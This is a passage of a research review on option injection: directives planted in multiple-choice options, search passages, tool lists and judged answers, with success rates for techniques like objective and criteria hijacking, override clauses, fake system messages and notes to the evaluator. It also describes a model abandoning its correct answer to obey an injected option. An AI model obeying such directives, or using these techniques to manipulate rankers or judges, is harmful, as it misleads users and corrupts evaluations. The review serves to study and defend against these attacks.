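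Ye and colleagues have better evidence that style matters. In a different kind of attack, they put invented reasoning into messages to OpenAI's models to make them comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 61% of the time when the text imitated a model's usual style of reasoning. When another model rewrote the text to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. This would explain how a line with no argument for E can still change an answer.

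The self-contradictory directive's ASR of 15.2% is hard to interpret because the directive names B as the correct answer and then recommends E. If a model follows the first half and switches from A to B, that counts as a successful attack, just as a switch to E does. On questions where B is the answer, the first half is a useful hint. GPT-5 mini lost 10.7 points with this directive and none with the plain request, but the published averages do not show which wrong answers it gave.

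### Where the directive appears

Moving the directive from last place to one of the first four more than doubled Qwen3-8B's ASR. It also increased the drop in accuracy from 4.2 to 20.2 points for Qwen3-8B, from 9.0 to 14.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 12.1 to 20.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

These effects are large, but the swap also moved one of the original options to E. If the researchers used the four places equally often, the correct answer moved to E in a quarter of cases. A model that tended to avoid a fifth option would then miss questions it had previously answered correctly, regardless of the directive, and one that never chose E would lose a quarter of its correct answers. But if the directive still named E, a model that obeyed it would choose the displaced option and be right a quarter of the time. Repeating the swap with a neutral sentence in place of the directive would show how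 much of the rise is due to rearranging the options.

Models often favour whichever instruction comes first. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, pairs of incompatible instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the same field name. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either. For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 86.7% with reasoning turned off and 73.2% with it on. When the same instructions came in separate messages, those figures were only 34.0% and 27.9%.

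This is a weak explanation for the position test, even though *OI-Bench* puts everything in one message. In both versions of the test, the genuine request to answer the question comes before all the options. If models simply followed the first instruction, they would follow that request wherever the directive was. An earlier directive may have more influence because models read it before the rival options, but that is a different effect. The results of Laddha and colleagues do suggest that any advantage of early placement could disappear or reverse in systems that send each candidate as a separate message. Front or back placement also matters when the candidates are search passages, as the next section explains.

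### Right working, wrong answer

Accuracy figures can't show whether a model fails to find the right answer or finds it and then gives another. To distinguish the two, Liou and colleagues examined 426,387 of the 432,000 replies from nine models. They left out xAI's model because a Grok model was one of the judges, and OpenAI's models because they couldn't see those models' reasoning.

Three language models sorted the replies into four types by majority vote. All four types appeared in replies to one question, which asks how the time a satellite takes to complete a circular orbit depends on the masses and the orbit's radius R. The correct answer is D, proportional to R^(3/2), and option E contains the zero-score threat with the override clause.

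| Type | How the model treats option E | Reply to the orbit question |
|---|---|---|
| Induced | Follows it with little sign of awareness | Begins the physics, then treats E as a special rule and answers E |
| Influenced | Shows a clear but weaker effect | Works out that D is correct, then answers E |
| Ignored | Concentrates on A to D without examining E | Works out that D is correct and answers D |
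| Rejected | Recognises E as a trick and refuses it | Works out that D is correct, dismisses E and answers D |

Gravity holds the satellite in its orbit, so GMm/R² = mv²/R, where G is the gravitational constant, M and m are the masses of the planet and the satellite, and v is the satellite's speed. Solving for the speed gives v = √(GM/R). The time for one revolution is the circumference divided by the speed, 2πR/v = 2π√(R³/GM). In the influenced reply, the model states on these grounds that D is correct. It then calls following the instruction in E "the safest bet" and answers E.

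Rejected replies were a small share for most models. Ignored replies were more common in several, especially the Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two DeepSeek models also had noticeable shares of induced and influenced replies. Liou and colleagues regard ignoring E as a partial failure because the model does not identify the trick, but a model that works out D and answers D has done what the user asked. The example does not support their claim that E still interferes with the reasoning in these cases.

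The shares are approximate. The judges' agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which Liou and colleagues call moderate. The prompt had also asked for an answer without reasoning, and a response with only an answer cannot contain an explicit rejection. When a model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

Models also seem to rarely acknowledge conflicts explicitly in other settings. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flagged or hedged a conflict between two instructions, and found them in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two.

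### Confusion about sources and confusion about priority

The influenced reply looks like priority confusion, because the model gave the text more authority than an answer option should have. The model didn't seem to mistake the source of the text (boundary confusion), since it located the instruction in choice E in its written reasoning.

Ye and colleagues argue that models obey such instructions because they confuse the sources of text. Chat systems put tags around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model itself. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify these tags from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on neutral web text in different tags, so that the probes could not rely on style. They then put real users' messages inside the tags for tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave an average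 probability of 76–88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

An ordinary multiple-choice prompt has no tags separating the options from the request. A directive can cause trouble even if no attacker wrote it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless text that resembles an instruction, such as to-do notes and formatting hints left in a document.

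Yet models can distinguish a command they should carry out from one they should only process. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of messages in which the user asks the model either to carry out a command or to summarise a note containing the same command. They varied the quotation marks and phrasing so that these could not reveal the difference. A probe trained on the internal activity of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B could still distinguish the two, with scores of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

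Yu and colleagues altered Qwen's internal activity along the direction that separated instructions from data. Altering it in layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, but altering it in layers 18 to 22 reversed 82–98% of choices. A model could therefore represent a sentence as only data and still act on it.

The two studies aren't necessarily in conflict. Yu and colleagues' messages explicitly tell the model what to do with the command, while Ye and colleagues' text is written in the style of one source but tagged as another. A directive in an answer option resembles both, because its heading marks it as a choice but it is phrased like an order from the person running the test. Both types of confusion probably contribute. Neither study varied the override clause, so they don't explain why that wording in particular is so effective.

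### Attention to the injected option

Language models use components called attention heads to determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next step. Liou and colleagues examined these heads in Qwen3-8B just before the model answered. For each head, they subtracted the average contribution from options A to D from the contribution from option E. The difference was strongly positive for several heads in the deep layers, closest to the output. Fine-tuning that made the model more resistant also reduced this difference.

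The excess attention is a correlation and could have causes other than the directive. Option E came last, so it was closest to the answer. The prompt also required the model to copy the text of its chosen option, so a model that had already chosen E would have to attend to it. An irrelevant fifth option might attract extra attention even without a directive, and the experiment had no neutral option to test this. *Attention Tracker* (2024) had found that attention moves from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack, but this was also only a correlation with the attack's success.

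Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) went further in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* by intervening inside the models. They used two tasks with four options each. In the first, a persuasive passage before the options supports a wrong answer to a factual question. In the second, which is an option injection in the sense used here, the model has to pick the best of four web documents, and one document ends with an instruction to favour it.

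The researchers ran each prompt with and without the manipulative text, then copied the activity of one component at a time from the clean run into the manipulated run. Most components made almost no difference, but a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the original choice. In Llama 3, copying the full output of one such head raised the probability of the correct answer to the factual questions by 47 percentage points. Copying only the head's attention pattern raised it by 42 points. The head was therefore copying whichever option it attended to rather than working out an answer, and the manipulative text had redirected its attention.

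Earlier heads set up this redirection. In the factual questions, they respond to key words in the persuasive passage and change a feature of the options' internal representations. The middle-layer heads then attend to the option with the highest value for that feature. When Sun and colleagues raised the value for any option, the model chose that option more often. They found the same pattern in four model families, including Qwen 3. Because only the target of attention has to change, the choice can jump from one option to another without a gradual loss of confidence. This fits the orbit example, in which the model keeps its correct working but gives a different answer.

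These results also cast doubt on whether the deep-layer pattern causes the choice. If the middle layers select the option, some of the extra attention in deeper layers may result from that selection. Sun and colleagues analysed only cases in which the manipulation had worked, so their evidence shows how successful attacks change a choice, but not how often attacks succeed or which wording works best.

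### Whose instruction is it?

There is good reason not to call all of this obedience a failure. In the *OI-Bench* prompt, the option is part of the user's own message. The model has no sign that anyone else wrote it, and developers train models to follow their users' instructions. Surveys sometimes check that respondents are paying attention by telling them to tick a particular box, and a careful respondent ticks it. A model that follows a special rule about option E might be doing the same.

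The model may also lack the information it needs to do better. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested 20 models on editing tasks in which a user pastes in a text and types a remark on the next line. The models worked the remark into the edited text in between 8% and 67% of cases. A blank line did not reliably help, but explicit markers around the pasted text significantly reduced the error in 19 models. With markers, the rate fell from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Here the models made the reverse mistake of treating the user's words as material, but for the same reason, because the message doesn't show where one source ends and another begins, though the user knows. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, now marks longer pastes in one of its interfaces to address this.

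The objection is strongest for the zero-score directives. They state a rule that an examiner could set, and they work much better than directives about bombs or bribes, as we would expect if models took them for exam rules. The objection is weaker for the other damaging directives. One is written as the model's own finished reasoning, which no user can supply. Another says that B is correct and that the model should therefore choose E, which is not a sensible rule under any reading. These two still lowered accuracy by 9 and 10 points.

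A model may also obey an instruction without having worked out whose it is. Laddha and colleagues put the same policy line either in the system message, where developers put their instructions, or in a user message with a label attributing it to the operator. In tasks that involved choosing tools or writing files, every model followed the line less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The models gave a developer's real channel less weight than a label anyone could type, so they were not reliably identifying who had authority.

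The objection fails when a third party wrote the candidate and the user wants the best one. Someone comparing kettles or job applicants has not asked the model to obey the sellers or the applicants. Yu and colleagues point out that whether a model should act on a command depends on the command's role in the user's task, not on its wording. A sentence that might be a legitimate rule in a teacher's quiz has no authority in a product listing. These conditions hold in most settings where option injection could do real harm, including search results, tool descriptions and essays submitted to an LLM judge.

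Some cases fall in between, such as when a teacher puts an instruction into an exam paper to catch students who paste the questions into a chatbot. The student is the user and wants the correct answer, while the teacher is a third party with a good reason for the trick. A model that obeys the instruction lets the student down, though many people would be glad it obeyed.

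## Can one passage take over a search ranking?

When a language model compares a handful of passages, an instruction inside one of them can usually make the model rank that passage first. In tests by Qian and colleagues, most of the larger models followed the instruction more than 90% of the time. The method works much less well for a single website owner trying to influence a complete search engine, partly because the added text can stop the search engine from finding the page at all.

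### How a language model reranks search results

A language model is too slow to read millions of pages for every query, so search systems work in two stages. First, a fast method picks likely candidates. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores each passage by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the passage's length. The language model then reorders only the best candidates, a step called reranking.

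In the pipeline that Yin and colleagues tested, BM25 finds 1,000 passages and the model reranks the top 100, using the setwise format with four passages at a time. The heapsort algorithm combines the model's picks into a final order by arranging the passages in a tree, with each winner above the passages it beat. A passage with an injection has to win several rounds to reach the top, but it faces at most three rivals at a time.

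### Two ways to redirect the ranker

Both injections from Qian and colleagues consist of a marker and a few lines addressed to the model. Decision Objective Hijacking ("objective hijacking") begins with an override clause, followed by a request for the letter of the marked passage. Finding a marker is much easier for the model than judging relevance, but the attacker has to know that the ranker replies with a letter.

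Decision Criteria Hijacking ("criteria hijacking") redefines relevance so that the marker outweighs every other consideration. A ranker that obeys still returns an ordinary-looking ranking.

The test data came from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Human assessors had graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer). For the pairwise test, the researchers paired a passage graded 3 with a lower-graded one and put the injection in the lower-graded one. For the listwise test, they used four passages in descending order of relevance and put the injection in the last. Each combination of model, format and injection had up to 4,096 cases. The researchers first had the model rank the passages without an injection, then counted how often the injection led it to prefer a passage it had ranked lower.

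### Success rates in each format

Yin and colleagues reran these experiments with the original code on different hardware. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for four models on the 2019 data, with the original figure first and the rerun second. An asterisk marks a difference of at least ten points.

| Model | Injection | Pairwise | Setwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
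| Qwen3-8B | Objective | 91, 96 | 72, 87* | 20, 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Criteria | 27, 8* | 62, 84* | 29, 38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Objective | 100, 99 | 98, 95 | 95, 93 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Criteria | 71, 71 | 91, 91 | 98, 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Objective | 100, 100 | 97, 100 | 79, 55* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Criteria | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Objective | 98, 99 | 98, 98 | 59, 40* |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Criteria | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |

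Across the rerun's eight models, 9 of the 48 figures for 2019 differed from the originals by ten points or more. Six of the nine were for the two smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Yin and colleagues suspect that small differences in the computing setup caused the changes. Some figures rose and others fell, so an individual figure for a small model is not very reliable.

The other three discrepancies, and one of Qwen3-1.7B's, involve objective hijacking in the listwise format, where the two teams used different injected text. The original text contained an error that made models return unusable replies. Yin and colleagues corrected it after consulting the original researchers, but they left this combination out of their later analyses because the corrected text no longer matched the text for the other formats.

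Even after the correction, objective hijacking worked less well on most listwise rankers, perhaps because a task with a one-letter answer doesn't suit a ranker that has to return a complete order. Many replies were still unusable. Llama-3.3-70B's 55% success rate counts only its 2,919 usable replies, and would be 39% if all 4,096 cases were counted. Gemma-3-27B gave very few usable listwise replies in the original study. In the rerun it gave more than 3,800 per injection, and the success rates were nearly the same as before.

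Neither team tested the pointwise format. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, did so with TREC passages from 2022. They measured the rate of false positives, where a model overestimates a passage's relevance compared with the human assessors. An instruction in English raised the rate from about 20% to 69% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from about 25% to 54% for Qwen3-32B. (The starting rates are approximate because the paper gives two slightly different baselines for each model.)

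GPT-OSS-20B overrated passages less often when the instruction was translated (38% in Russian and 18% in Swahili), but Qwen3-32B overrated them more often in Russian (62%) than in English.

### The effect on a page of results

Both teams used nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores the first ten results, to measure the harm to the person searching. Each passage contributes its grade divided by log₂(position + 1), so the divisor is 1 in first place, 1.585 in second and 2 in third. The score is the total divided by the total for the best possible order, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

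Suppose a search has only three passages, with grades of 3, 2 and 0:

| Grades in ranked order | Total | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26 | 1.00 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 0/1 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 = 2.89 | 0.68 |

Moving the irrelevant passage to the top lowers the score by about a third, even though the other two passages remain in the right order.

In Yin and colleagues' full pipeline, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.729 without injections. With injections at the end of passages, its score fell to 0.098 for criteria hijacking and 0.074 for objective hijacking. BM25 alone scored 0.506, so a search engine under either attack would rank results much better without the language model. Across 15 models, the average score fell from 0.658 to 0.295. Qian and colleagues had found a similar drop for the older Llama-3-70B, from 0.743 to 0.074.

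These results don't show what one attacker could achieve. Every candidate with a grade of 0 carried the injection and no relevant candidate did, so a relevant passage often had to beat several injected passages at once. By the formula above, inserting a single irrelevant passage at the top can lower a query's score by at most about 0.4, whereas Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.65 on average. A loss that large requires irrelevant passages in several of the top places. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would seldom know which candidates were irrelevant or be able to edit them all.

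### One attacker, one page

In a later study, *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues from the same group attacked one document at a time. They used Amazon product searches, with Qwen3-8B as a listwise ranker of ten candidates. They added the criteria-hijacking text to the product ranked last and checked whether it reached the top five. They ran 200 queries with BM25, which matches words, as the first stage and 200 with a dense retriever, which compares numerical representations of meaning.

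When the researchers kept the other nine candidates fixed, the attacked product reached the top five in 65.0% of cases with BM25 and 73.5% with the dense retriever. When they updated the search index and reran the search, the figures fell to 15.5% and 25.5%. The injected text was unrelated to the product, so it made the listing a poorer match for the query. About half of the attacked products dropped out of BM25's ten candidates, and about a third dropped out of the dense retriever's.

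An attacker can avoid most of this loss with more effort. Yin and colleagues tested a method in which a second model writes persuasive text for each query and repeats the query several times. With the full search, products promoted this way reached the top five in 62.5% of cases with BM25 and 72.5% with the dense retriever.

Qian and colleagues tested a single injection on real web pages. They had Llama-3 rerank the top ten Google results for each of ten popular queries, then added an injection to the end of the page it had ranked last. They repeated this with 11 wordings of the ranking request. Depending on the wording, the page moved an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8 to 2.3 places with the 70-billion-parameter model. On these averages, the attacked page would typically have stayed in the lower half of the results.

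### Are larger models easier to fool?

Qian and colleagues conclude from their main experiment that stronger models are more vulnerable, although their web-page test suggests the opposite. That test was small, and the averages for the 70-billion-parameter model are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests they come from eight queries instead of ten.

Comparing sizes within one family is a fairer test, because models in a family have similar training. This table shows the ASRs, in per cent, that Yin and colleagues found for two families on the 2019 data. Model names include the number of parameters in billions.

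| Model | Objective, pairwise | Objective, setwise | Criteria, pairwise | Criteria, setwise | Criteria, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61 | 56 | 38 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 95 | 71 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 76 | 75 | 37 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 73 | 3 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 87 | 8 | 84 | 38 |
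| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 89 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 97 |

Gemma-3 becomes more vulnerable with size in almost every column. The exception is criteria hijacking in the pairwise format, where the success rate falls from 92% to 71% between the two largest models. Qwen3's vulnerability changes much less regularly with size. In the pairwise format, objective hijacking almost always succeeds against its smallest model, while the success rate for criteria hijacking drops from 75% to 3%, then rises to 98% as the models get larger.

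Low rates in very small models don't necessarily mean they are safe. Gemma-3-1B often failed to return a valid answer, and its rankings scored only 0.233 without any injection, less than half of BM25's score. A model that can't follow the ranking instructions probably can't follow an attacker's either, so some of the rise with size may reflect basic competence. Most rates are already near 90% or above at 12 to 14 billion parameters, so the data can't show much about larger models.

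The number of parameters a model uses for each token doesn't seem to matter much. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion, yet its average ASR was 85%, compared with 84% for Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its parameters.

A model's overall quality depends on its training as well as its size, and newer models have been trained differently. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found in *This is an Excellent Paper* that most frontier models resisted simple injections when grading, while older and smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible.

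### Placement, length and subject

An attacker can put the injection at the beginning or the end of a passage. Qian and colleagues describe the attack as equally effective in either place, but their figures include an exception. With criteria hijacking in the pairwise format, the attack succeeded against Qwen3-32B 95% of the time when the injection came at the end and 59% at the beginning. Yin and colleagues found almost the same gap.

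Other models showed little difference in the pairwise format. In the setwise format, injected text usually worked better at the end, by roughly 20 points for criteria hijacking in most Qwen3 models and by 10 to 20 points for objective hijacking in Gemma-3. Text at the end also harmed the search results more, with nDCG@10 falling significantly further in 14 of the 15 models that Yin and colleagues tested. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.297 when objective hijacking text came at the beginning of passages, four times its score when the same text came at the end.

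An attack's success also depends on where the attacked passage sits in the list. In the product-search study, Yin and colleagues swapped the attacked product between sixth and tenth position in the ranker's input and kept the other eight products in place. The share of attacked products that reached the top three was about 35 percentage points higher from tenth position than from sixth. In one group of products, it rose from 49% to 84%. Attacks with machine-optimised strings, which hardly worked from either position, gained less than three points from the move. This suggests that the later position strengthened the instruction and did not simply favour whichever product was there.

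In *OI-Bench*, by contrast, a directive did more damage among the first four options than in last place, although that result is harder to interpret. Still, the two results show that no single position is safe for an untrusted candidate.

The injections also worked on other subjects. Yin and colleagues repeated their tests on specialised collections from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many kinds of search. Models' average ASRs on the TREC data and on BEIR had a correlation of 0.97, although every model's rate was slightly lower on BEIR.

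Rates were highest on DBpedia, whose encyclopaedia entries average 50 words, lower on TREC-COVID, whose documents average 161, and lower still on Touché-2020, whose arguments average 292. The researchers suggest that longer documents dilute the injection. But SciFact, whose scientific texts average 214 words, had lower rates than Touché-2020 despite its shorter documents. They attribute this to SciFact's simpler grading, which only separates relevant from irrelevant. Because the collections differ in many ways besides length, adding harmless text to the same attacked passages would test the dilution idea more directly.

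### Why did Flan-T5 resist?

Neither injection had much effect on Google's Flan-T5-Large (0.8 billion parameters) or Flan-T5-XL (3 billion), which each had an average ASR of about 3% in Yin and colleagues' tests. Both are encoder-decoder models. The encoder reads the whole input, relating each word to the words on both sides of it, and the decoder then writes the reply. The other models in the study are decoder-only, like most current chatbots, so they can relate each word only to the words before it.

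The published averages understate the gap between Flan-T5 and the small decoder-only models. Flan-T5's averages cover only the pairwise and setwise formats, while the decoder-only averages also include the listwise format, where small models had lower rates. Without the listwise results, the averages are 3% for Flan-T5-XL, 56% for Qwen3-1.7B and 46% for Gemma-3-4B.

Unlike Gemma-3-1B, the Flan-T5 models ranked passages competently. Flan-T5-XL scored 0.695 on nDCG@10 without injections, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. With injections, Flan-T5-XL's score stayed between 0.69 and 0.71, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell as low as 0.134.

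However, neither Flan-T5 model could return a valid ordered list, with or without an injection, so their 0% attack success rates in the listwise table are not evidence of resistance. The researchers blame the listwise prompt, which requires a precise format, and note that earlier work got similar models to produce lists with prompts designed for those models.

Yin and colleagues offer two explanations for Flan-T5's resistance, neither of which they tested. Reading the input in both directions may reduce the influence of text near the end, and the model's early training, which involved filling in missing stretches of text, may have taught it to detect words that don't belong. A third possibility is that Flan-T5 is worse at following unfamiliar instructions, which would explain both its resistance and its failure to produce lists. Testing an encoder-decoder model trained like a modern chatbot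 would help separate these explanations. The injections were also written for chatbot-style models, so an attack adapted to Flan-T5 might work better.

### Evidence from newer models

There may be no published test of these two injections on rankers built from models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from search agents, which look up web pages and write a recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers replaced the first search result with a page whose hidden text instructed the agent to recommend a particular product or service. The hidden instruction worked in 1 of 44 cases for each of two Gemini models and never for the other 11 models.

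False evidence was far more effective. The agents endorsed a recommendation in 24.8% of cases on average when three planted results appeared to support it independently. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) also found that, on two Claude models, plain claims about a business's ranking generally worked better than directives.

Newer models may well be better at ignoring commands in web pages, but the study of search agents can't show this for rankers. Chen and colleagues put the instruction in parts of the page that a reader doesn't see, such as comments in the code. False evidence hidden in the same places succeeded in only 2.4% of cases on average, so the placement could account for much of the instruction's failure. An agent can also run another search or explain its doubts, while a ranker has to choose among the passages it receives and reply in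 a fixed format.

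## Are LLM judges and tool-choosing agents affected too?

Instructions inside an option also affect models that choose software tools or judge other models' answers, though some judges released in 2026 are barely affected. In one test, adding a short note to the evaluator at the end of the worse of two answers reversed 49% of one judge's correct verdicts and 0.4% of another's.

### An extra tool and an extra answer

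Liou and colleagues repeated their option-injection test on two datasets that resemble practical decisions. In ToolE, the model chooses which of ten similar software tools suits a user's request. The researchers added a directive as an eleventh option to 995 of these questions. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of chatbot answers rated on several qualities. The model had to say which answer was better in one of those qualities, and the higher-rated answer counted as correct. The researchers added the directive as a third option to 1,316 questions.

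Four models took both tests. As with the exam questions, threats had the highest average attack success rate (ASR) of the four families of directive. These are the results under threats, in per cent:

| Model | ToolE accuracy, without and with | ToolE ASR | ToolE adoption | HelpSteer2 accuracy, without and with | HelpSteer2 ASR | HelpSteer2 adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9, 78.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 71.0, 72.1 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
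| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7, 60.3 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 68.8, 65.5 | 14.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.6, 58.0 | 26.5 | 24.5 | 69.8, 61.6 | 20.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1, 62.5 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 70.2, 59.4 | 28.4 | 16.1 |
| Mean | 75.0, 64.7 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 70.0, 64.7 | 18.2 | 9.3 |

On ToolE, the ASR and the adoption rate are close for every model, so when a model abandoned the right tool, it probably chose the injected option in most cases.

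On HelpSteer2, by contrast, Haiku changed about 10% of its correct verdicts in each of the four families but picked the injected option in only 0.3% to 1.3% of cases. Out of 100 pairs under threats, Haiku first judged 71 correctly and then changed about 7 of those verdicts. If the ASR is a share of correct verdicts, at most one of the 7 went to the injected option, and the others went to the wrong real answer or ended in an unusable reply. Haiku also corrected about 8 verdicts that it had first got wrong. A threat to make the model choose the injected option gives it no reason to prefer one real answer to the other, so these changes look like ordinary instability between two answers of similar quality, where any added text might change the verdict.

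The other three models had a similar background rate. In the family that affected each of them least, they changed between 9.5% and 11.8% of their correct verdicts and picked the injected option in less than 2% of cases. About a tenth of correct verdicts therefore seem to change whatever the third option contains, although confirming this would require testing a neutral option. Subtracting this background rate from the mean ASR under threats leaves about 8%, close to the mean adoption rate of 9.3%.

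The threats lowered mean accuracy by about 10 points on ToolE, compared with about 5 on HelpSteer2. The models also adopted the injected option more often on ToolE, even though HelpSteer2 has the higher attack success rate (ASR).

The most effective family of injected instructions differed between models. Qwen3-8B picked the injected tool in 21.3% of cases under instructional interference, the family that includes flattery and imitation reasoning, and in 13.7% under threats. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 6.4% and 20.2%.

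Haiku's accuracy on ToolE stayed within about one point of its standard score in every family. This suggests that its gains on the exam questions came from a faulty baseline, since more careful reasoning should have improved its tool choices too.

### From an extra tool to a tampered description

The injected option in ToolE is not a tool. A real attacker would probably publish a working tool and put the directive in its description, which an agent reads when it decides what to call. (An agent is a model that can act, for example by running programs or sending messages.)

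The ToolE figures could be too low or too high to predict how often a tampered tool description would succeed. The rate could be higher when the tampered tool suits the request, because the model then has a legitimate reason to choose it and the directive only has to sway the choice among similar tools. But a long description might dilute the directive, as longer documents may have done in the search tests. Agents also usually receive their tools as a structured list of names, descriptions and parameters, not as lettered options in a user's question. ToolE does show that models sometimes obey a directive when choosing a tool.

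Adoption is the more useful measure for this kind of attack because an agent that calls the attacker's tool hands over whatever the call contains, such as a customer's address or a private file, while an agent that switches to another honest tool may just do the job badly. The attacker's tool also sends a reply, which becomes part of the model's input and can include further instructions. One wrong choice could therefore lead to the data theft and fraud that Greshake and colleagues warned about in 2023.

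If the injected option had been a real tool, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have called it in 20% to 25% of cases when the injection used threats, and Haiku in fewer than 2%. Even Haiku's rate could matter for an agent that makes hundreds of tool choices a day, if each choice involves a new description from a different attacker.

### A note to the evaluator inside one answer

An LLM judge seldom sees an answer that contains only an instruction. A more realistic attacker writes one of the competing answers and adds a sentence or two at the end. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested this on 14 *decision models*, which answer a fixed question, such as which of two answers is better, by giving a probability for each option. They don't write any text, so running them takes little compute. The paper compared them with generative judges, which are ordinary language models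 that write out a verdict.

Subramanian used 150 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 150 from LLMBar, where one follows the user's instructions better. The worse answer in each pair ended with one of three texts:

- The *note to the evaluator* claims that someone has checked the answer against the reference solution, and asks for it to be rated as the better one.
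- The *fake system message* imitates the format of a developer's message and orders the judge to select the answer.
- The *self-assertion* is a claim by the answer's author to have checked every step. It makes no request.

The ASR here is the share of verdicts that were correct without the added text and became wrong with it. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Subramanian combined the two results into one verdict. All the judges were told to ignore any claims in the answers about grading, so the rates measure how often the attack worked despite a warning.

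The table gives the results, in per cent, for eight of the decision models and all five generative judges. The accuracy column covers JudgeBench pairs without added text.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy | ASR, note | ASR, fake system message | ASR, self-assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | Decision | 83.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | Decision | 74.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
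| pplx-decider 1.2 | Decision | 81.1 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 82.3 | 23.3 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Kev-4B | Decision | 66.6 | 32.2 | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Clef-flash | Decision | 68.0 | 40.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Mercury-Decide | Decision | 79.7 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | Generative | 94.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | Generative | 93.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Generative | 84.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
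| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 70.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Generative | 65.6 | 77.3 | 42.8 | Not reported |

Five of the 14 decision models resisted the note about as well as the Claude and GPT judges. The other nine reversed between 16.7% and 49.0% of their correct verdicts. A judge's accuracy is a poor predictor of which group it belongs to. Jev was 12 points more accurate than Haiku 5.5 on JudgeBench, but Jev's attack success rate was ten times as high.

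Subramanian attributes the weakness mainly to small size, because Qwen3.5-4B did even worse than Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size built on the same base model. But the evidence on size is mixed. Perplexity's decision model had an ASR of 16.7% with 4.5 billion parameters and 4.7% with 27 billion, and Cloudflare's Clef models show a similar difference. Kev's ASR instead rose from 32% with 4 billion parameters to 36% with 9 billion. As with the search rankers, training probably matters as much as size.

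Variation between identical requests explains far fewer of the reversals on JudgeBench than on HelpSteer2. Subramanian sent 50 JudgeBench requests twice to five of the decision models, and they repeated their verdicts 96% to 100% of the time. The self-assertion is also a rough control, since it adds text but contains no request. It reversed one of Jev's correct verdicts (0.4%), while the note reversed 23.3% of them.

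Both texts claim that the answer matches an official solution, but the note also seems to come from someone other than the author and asks for a verdict. Subramanian changed both features at once, so Jev may have responded to the apparent third party, the request, or both.

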